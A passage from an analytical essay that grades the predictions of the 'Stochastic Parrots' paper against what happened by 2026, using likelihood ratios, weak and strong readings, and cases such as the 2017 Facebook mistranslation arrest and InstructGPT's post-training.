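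### Grades

| Statement | Specificity (0–4) | Falsifiable by December 2026 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even large companies cannot fully retrain often enough to follow social change | 2 | Partly | Not borne out |
| Models will preserve older, less inclusive views | 2 | Partly | Partly borne out |
| Automatic captions may never be good enough to replace human ones | 2 | Partly | Not borne out for live American television; undecidable elsewhere |
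| The largest models are too slow for live speech recognition | 2 | Yes | Partly borne out |
| Later models will train on machine-written text | 2 | Yes | Borne out |
| Stereotypes will spread from model to model through that text | 2 | Partly | Undecidable |
| People will use models to write term papers | 2 | Yes | Borne out |
| People will run social media bots on models | 2 | Yes | Borne out |
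| Extremists could use models to fill recruitment boards | 2 | No | Undecidable |
| Training costs will limit who can contribute to research | 2 | Partly | Borne out for training leading models; partly borne out for research on them |
| Training costs will limit which languages benefit | 2 | Partly | Partly borne out |

The claim about retraining is only partly falsifiable because Bender and colleagues didn't say how often models should be retrained. Someone who thinks a model should follow a change in language within weeks could still call the claim correct. The grade for captions would change if the broadcast captions in the Gallaudet study turned out to be largely automatic, since the study would then have mostly compared automatic captions with other automatic captions.

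Of the two predictions about misuse that came true, the one about essay-writing deserves more credit. It was a fairly obvious use for a program that writes fluent text on request, but Weidinger and colleagues still classed cheating as unobserved in June 2022. When Bender and colleagues wrote about bots, one was already running on GPT-3, so they were describing an existing practice that then grew.

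## Credit for vague predictions and predictions that mix technologies

Bender and colleagues were right about social media bots, but that took no foresight, because such a bot was already running when they wrote. Much of the argument over the June 2026 article was about the difference between being right and deserving credit for it.

### Replies to the article

Several commenters in thdr's Hacker News discussion defended the critics. One asked whether a researcher who discovers that smoking damages the lungs must also invent a safe way to smoke. Another compared the critics to a red team, security specialists who look for a system's weaknesses so that colleagues can fix them. They argued that the critics described real harms while companies still had time to act, and that fixing the harms was the companies' job.

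An objector replied that it isn't useful to keep paying people whose criticism amounts to "bad things could happen". Another wrote that a red team proves its point with a working demonstration, which the Parrots paper lacks. He added that the paper's concerns about bias covered systems older than LLMs, and that summaries like the article's rest only on the inference that prejudiced text must produce prejudiced models. On this view, a prediction that anyone could have made from evidence about other machines isn't evidence of good judgement.

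The defenders are right that a critic need not supply a solution, because a warning is just as accurate without one. The paper did recommend some solutions, including a budget for documenting data. But the smoking comparison sets a high standard for evidence. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who followed British doctors from 1951, reported how deaths from lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. Bender and colleagues had no measurements of their own and cited other researchers' demonstrations.

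The objection about older systems is partly right. Some of the evidence came from BERT, ELMo, GPT and GPT-2, which all fit the paper's definition of a language model, but none of them had gone through the post-training that chatbots now get.

This objection applies much more strongly to the article. It cites as proof a hiring tool at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women", software that underestimated how ill Black patients were, and an Apple credit card that gave wives lower limits than their husbands. None of these was an LLM. All three stories became public in 2018 or 2019, so they can't confirm predictions made in 2021. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple card and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

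### Credit as a ratio of probabilities

The likelihood ratio puts a number on how much a correct prediction should impress anyone:

LR = P(outcome, on the critic's view) / P(outcome, on the rival view)

The new odds that the critic's view is the better one are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The observer starts undecided, at 50%, and the critic thinks the event is 90% likely.

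| Rival's probability for the event | Ratio if it happens | Observer's new confidence in the critic | Ratio if it does not happen | Observer's new confidence in the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 | 53% | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 | 33% |
| 20% | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 82% | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 11% |

A correct prediction gains the critic three percentage points if the rival also expected the event, and 32 if the rival thought it unlikely, though in the second case a wrong prediction would have lost the critic 39. Five correct safe predictions multiply the odds in the critic's favor by 1.125⁵ ≈ 1.8, which raises the observer's confidence in the critic to 64%, compared with 82% after one bold success. This assumes the five are independent. If they all follow from one widely known fact, such as that web text contains prejudice, they count for little more than one prediction.

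The critics' score also depends on whom they are compared with. They were often strikingly right compared with advertising that presents AI as neutral and reliable, but much less often right about claims doubted by other researchers who had read the same studies. The critics' defenders tend to make the first comparison and their objectors the second, which explains a good part of the disagreement between them.

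### A shared belief and a disputed one

Informed people in 2020 already agreed that language models pick up bias from their training text. Bender and colleagues called it "well established by now". OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 was more likely to follow 83% of 388 occupations with a male word than with a female one. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language, endorsed most of the paper's content before attacking it. He published his criticism in January 2021, less than six weeks before the conference.

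Journalists and linguists had the same impression. VentureBeat's *In firing Timnit Gebru, Google puts commercial interests ahead of ethics* described the work as spotlighting "well-understood problems", and *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, said it "should not really have ruffled any feathers". Suppose, again for illustration, that the critics were 98% sure that text-trained models would go on reproducing bias and that other researchers were 95% sure. The ratio is 1.03, which moves an undecided observer from 50% to 51%. The critics may deserve a great deal of credit for gathering the findings and drawing attention to them outside the field, but not for prediction.

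Researchers disagreed about whether enlarging language models would bring the field closer to machines with general language ability. Bender and colleagues thought it "far from clear". OpenAI was spending heavily on the bet that it would, encouraged by its January 2020 finding that prediction errors fell smoothly as models grew. Larger models, with further training, now write software and prove theorems. If "far from clear" meant a 20% chance of such progress by 2026, and the optimists would have said 60%, the likelihood ratio is 1/3, and an observer's confidence in the critics falls from 50% to 25%.

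Both of those numbers are guesses about what people meant. A reader who takes "far from clear" to mean 40% gets a ratio of 2/3 and a fall to 40%. Under either reading, the critics lose more credit on this claim than they gained on the claim about bias. They gain more from a few less obvious predictions, such as that machine-written text would end up in later training data.

### Weak and strong readings

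A vague prediction earns little credit because it would have been right in many cases. Suppose the rival view allows ten equally likely outcomes. A critic who correctly predicts one of them with certainty gets a ratio of 1 / 0.1 = 10. A critic whose prediction fits eight of the ten gets 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. A prediction of "real-world harm" fits almost every future in which many people use a technology, so its ratio is close to 1.

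A scorer can grade a vague statement twice, once on the weakest reading that someone in 2021 could reasonably have defended and once on the strongest. If the grades agree, the vagueness doesn't affect the score. If they differ, the critic gets only the credit that the weak reading earns, because the critic could have fallen back on that reading if things had gone the other way. Likewise, a scorer who calls the critic wrong when only the strong reading is false should specify that only that reading failed.

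Goldberg's exchange with his readers shows that honest readers can interpret the same section very differently. He read the paper's section on harms as requiring that good language models not write slurs or expressions such as "woman doctors" as often as people do. He objected that a model of human language should include slurs, if only so that it can recognise them. One reader replied that the section describes what can happen under stated conditions, and pointed to its repeated "if". A day later Goldberg added a note conceding that the section could also be read as advice to careful users, in which case most of his complaint no longer applied.

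| Claim | Weak reading and grade | Strong reading and grade |
|---|---|---|
| Models amplify bias | They add to the amount of biased text in the world: borne out | They write text more biased than their training data: undecidable |
| Language models can be too big | A huge dataset does not by itself make a model fair: borne out | A larger model does more harm than a smaller one built with equal care: partly borne out |
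| Nobody is accountable for generated text | No person composed the sentence and vouches for it: borne out | Nobody has to answer for the harm it does: partly borne out |

The weak readings all proved correct but get almost no credit, because Goldberg and most other researchers would have accepted them. His main complaint, about the second row, was that small models can be just as racist, opaque and wasteful as large ones, so people worried about size would conclude that small models are safe. The reader who had pointed to the repeated "if" also replied that size does matter for understanding a model, since researchers could probably figure out how a 100-parameter model works. No model that small writes like GPT-3, so the example is hypothetical, but it is a reasonable answer to Goldberg's claim that size has nothing to do with any of the concerns.

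The strong reading scores only "partly" because the evidence since then is mixed. Larger models memorise more and have shown more prejudice against dialects, but they have shown less overt prejudice. One model with many more parameters than GPT-3 also took less energy to train.

### The arrest of 2017

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian building worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer in Beitar Ilit, the Israeli settlement in the West Bank where he worked. He captioned it "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him.

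The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, according to *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (Language Log, 2017), which quotes the report. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that a police spokeswoman confirmed the mistake. *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (Arab News, 2017) reports that the police confirmed only the arrest, on suspicion of incitement, and the release. They would neither confirm nor deny the rest of Haaretz's account.

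Readers of Language Log tried to work out what had gone wrong. The man had used an informal greeting, roughly "may He give them a good morning", which is one letter away from a verb meaning "slaughter them". Dropping a different letter gives a word that can mean "hurt". One reader suspected that the greeting is rare in formal Arabic and might not have appeared in the software's training texts. These are outsiders' guesses, although several of the readers knew Arabic well.

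Bender and colleagues tell this story in their section on harms, with two reservations. They write that translation "differs somewhat" from their other cases because the person who wrote the original post did mean something. They also admit that the example is only a short phrase and ask readers to imagine how a large language model could hide errors in longer passages. The paper's conclusion omits both reservations and lists "wrongful arrest" among the harms that may follow when people mistake a language model's output for the words of someone accountable.

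Whether Facebook's software was a language model depends on the definition. IBTimes UK notes in *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* that Facebook had announced in August 2017 that it had moved to neural machine translation. Such a system writes its translation one token at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it, much as GPT-3 does. But it learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, and it has to translate a given sentence instead of continuing a text freely. Bender herself now lists translation software and LLMs as different technologies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and describes lumping such systems together under one name as "part of the marketing pitch".

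The arrest is good evidence of how people treat a program's output. Officers who knew no Arabic took a program's words as the suspect's own without checking them, and people have since made the same mistake with chatbot answers. But the arrest is poor evidence about large language models or fluency, because the words "attack them" can mislead without a fluent paragraph around them, and a printed dictionary with the same error could have had the same effect.

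The best-known wrongful arrests since then in which software misled the police involve facial recognition. For example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed. As a statement about LLMs, the warning in the paper's conclusion scores 1 for specificity and is rated not falsifiable, and its accuracy is undecidable.

### When evidence carries over

Evidence about one technology supports a prediction about another if the same mechanism produces the effect in both. For example, many language programs before BERT used word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues found that women's names were closer to words about family in these vectors, and men's names were closer to words about careers. BERT and GPT-3 also learn which words go together in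 text that people wrote, so researchers had good reason to expect the same associations in those models, and they found them.

Post-training removed most open stereotypes but left the prejudice against dialects, so findings from BERT are a poor guide to what a chatbot will say when asked about a particular group, but a better guide to how it treats dialects. The early evidence was about what models learn from text, and it predicts a chatbot's behaviour only where later training has not changed what the model learned.

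A critic can allow for this by attaching a probability, t, to the assumption that the mechanism carries over:

P(effect in the new system) = t × P(effect if the mechanism carries over) + (1 − t) × P(effect otherwise)

Suppose the effect is 95% likely if the mechanism carries over and 50% likely if it does not. For a newer model that also trains only on text, t might be 0.95, which gives 93%. For a chatbot with extensive post-training, t might be 0.5, which gives 73%. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show why it is a mistake to quote the same confidence for both. In early 2021 hardly anyone could have known what t should be for chatbots, which was a reason to be less confident in predictions about them.

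Only the method behind the 284-tonne carbon estimate for the translation search carried over to LLMs. It multiplies power by running time, so it works for any model. The amount itself doesn't show what training an LLM emits, because the estimate was for a design search, not an ordinary training run. GPT-3's training emitted even more, but that was a coincidence, and a critic earns no credit for it.

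The article's examples also differ in how much they bear on LLMs. Amazon's hiring tool learned to favor men from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. A language model can pick up bias from prejudiced text in a similar way, so the case has some bearing on LLMs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that the hospital software judged how ill patients were by predicting the cost of their care. American hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the software rated the Black patients healthier. This error had nothing to do with language, and a language model could make it only if somebody asked it to use cost as a measure of illness.

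### Warnings that change the outcome

If developers reduced bias because critics had warned them, a chatbot that passes a bias test counts as a success for the critics. But any failed warning could be excused the same way.

The year 2000 computer bug is the usual example. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and experts predicted widespread failures. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. The repairs may have averted a disaster, but Italy and South Korea prepared much less and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the warnings were exaggerated.

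Language models allow a better comparison, because developers can test a model before and after post-training. When Meta did this with Llama 2, the model wrote toxic text far more often before post-training. The forecast by Bender and colleagues therefore holds for models without post-training, the kind they knew about. The harm they described would have reached users if developers had released the untreated model as a chatbot.

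It is much harder to show that the Parrots paper's warning brought about the remedy. When OpenAI presented InstructGPT in 2022, its researchers cited the paper, among other sources, for the statement that language models make up facts and write biased or toxic text, so they knew of the criticism. But OpenAI had already published work on training language models with human ratings in 2019 and 2020, before the paper existed. It also had a commercial motive, since customers wanted a model that followed instructions. Microsoft had learned in 2016 how an offensive bot could harm a company, when it withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. The remedy was modest at first. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic texts than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and it was no better on the bias tests.

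There is a stronger case that the paper influenced disclosure in one project, BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters released in July 2022. More than a thousand researchers collaborated on it, and they planned and documented its training text, about 1.6 terabytes in 46 languages, as they collected it. Two of the paper's four authors helped to carry out its advice there: Angelina McMillan-Major, who led work on cataloguing the sources, and Margaret Mitchell. The companies with the most widely used chatbots moved toward disclosing less. When Google withheld its image generator Imagen in 2022, the critics it cited by name were Birhane and her colleagues.

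Excusing a critic's failed prediction would require evidence that the developer knew of the warning, acted because of it when it otherwise would not have, and reduced the harm by doing so. Internal emails or testimony from the people who made the decision could establish the second point, but citations can't. Without such evidence, the fair grade is "undecidable", which leaves the critic's score unchanged.

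The excuse that developers heeded a warning also requires that they followed its advice. Bender and colleagues urged the field to turn away from ever larger models and to collect only text it could document. Developers did neither and reduced the crude stereotypes by other means. The warning may have made them try harder, but the critics had given little reason to expect those other means to work as well as they did.

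### Slogans and metaphors

Most people who argue about the Parrots paper are thinking of its title phrase, not its text. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *🎯🦜* that he respects the authors but has grown "more disoriented" about what the paper claims compared with what people say it claims. "Stochastic parrots" can stand for the view that LLMs copy, that they cannot reason, that they have no contact with the world, or that nobody answers for what they write. Someone who loses an argument over one of these views can switch to another without noticing.

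Writers shouldn't be held responsible for uses of their work that they have rejected. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited the Parrots paper to support its claim that AI with human-competitive intelligence could pose profound risks to society. Within days the paper's four listed authors published a statement objecting that the letter ignored harms already taking place. They had never argued that language models were close to human intelligence, so it would be unfair to count that claim against them.

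The parrot slogan is more closely linked to the critics themselves. *Media*, Bender's own list of her press coverage, includes a Swiss broadcast from July 2025 whose French title quotes her as calling AI a stochastic parrot without the ability to reason. A 2024 article in Le Monde has the headline "Chatbots are like parrots, they repeat without understanding". Editors write headlines, and translation may have made her words sound stronger. Bender did add "This film is terrible" next to one documentary, but the lack of a similar note beside a headline is weak evidence that she endorses it. Still, readers had good reason to think the critics claimed that "AI is a stochastic parrot", and Mitchell's 2026 post denying that they did corrects a mistake that the critics' own interviews helped to spread.

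A later clarification should count when the original text supports it. Goldberg reports that Gebru told him on social media that the paper counted the size of the training data as part of a model's size. He had not read it that way and found the wording odd. But the paper's opening sentence measures the size of language models by "the number of parameters and size of training data", so Gebru was repeating what she and her colleagues had written.

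The paper only partly supports Bender's statement that the parrot is a metaphor and not an empirical hypothesis. The parrot is plainly a figure of speech, but the words before it in the same sentence literally describe a system that haphazardly joins sequences "it has observed in its vast training data", without reference to meaning. "Haphazardly" and "observed" are claims about how the system works. Experiments can bear on them, so calling the parrot a metaphor doesn't exempt the description from testing.

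### What the paper left out

Grading a critic's statements one by one ignores what the critic failed to predict. A critic who makes a single safe prediction scores perfectly but may have missed everything important. A complete record would need both the share of the critic's warnings that came true and the share of actual harms that the critic had warned about.

Bender has said that the Parrots paper missed the exploitation of data workers, the people who label and filter text for developers. In January 2023 TIME magazine reported that workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, had read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI used their labels to build a filter for toxic text. The Parrots paper asked developers to deal with prejudice and abuse in training text, but did not consider who would have to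 read it. The omission was avoidable, because Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri had published *Ghost Work*, a book about such hidden workers, in 2019.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google, obscures this omission. In *stochastic parrots day*, DAIR writes that "many of the harms the paper has warned about and more" have occurred, and its first example is exploited workers filtering hateful content. The words "and more" keep the sentence accurate, but most readers will think the paper predicted this example.

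The Parrots paper's section on harms also leaves out copyright and the loss of paid work, now two of the most bitter disputes about LLMs. Nine months later, Weidinger and colleagues listed the loss of income for creative workers. The comparison is a little unfair because they had more time, a larger team and the Parrots paper to build on, but it does show that somebody could see the problem in 2021.

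### Whether a critique is a forecast

Many of the paper's sympathisers would object to scoring it against what happened. They could say that a critique is meant to make people weigh the costs before they act, and that its warnings can be right even if the harm never occurs. Bender and colleagues recommend the "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. The team wouldn't grade its list by how many of the imagined failures happened, because it hopes that none will.

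This is a good defence of the paper's recommendations and most of its warnings. The sensible way to judge a precaution is by what people knew when they took it. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth taking when:

p × L > C

In an invented example, a precaution that costs 1 would prevent a loss of 50, so it is worth taking whenever the loss is more than 2% likely. A warning can therefore be sound even if the harm will probably never happen, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the critic was right to give it.

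But the calculation still needs p, the probability of the harm. The inspector's rules rest on long experience of how often buildings burn and how people die in them, and a critic who wants a whole field to change direction asks for far more than a clear exit. If the critic overstates the probability, the field gives up benefits for nothing. A critic who warns of many low-probability harms, none of which happen, has probably been overstating their probability.

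*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* uses the words "we foresee" about biased text, and two of its authors, Gebru and Mitchell, later took credit for a warning. In an article quoted in AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022), they wrote that Lemoine's claim about LaMDA "shows we were right to be concerned". Since they accept credit for a warning they think came true, it is fair to check the paper's other warnings too.

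The same holds for enthusiasts' predictions. One of Goldberg's readers fairly complained that Goldberg wanted the critics to declare their assumptions, when researchers who assumed that bigger models were better had never had to declare theirs. Enthusiasts in 2020 also made plenty of vague promises, and the likelihood ratio applies in the same way to a promise that AI "could" transform medicine and a warning that AI "could" spread extremism.
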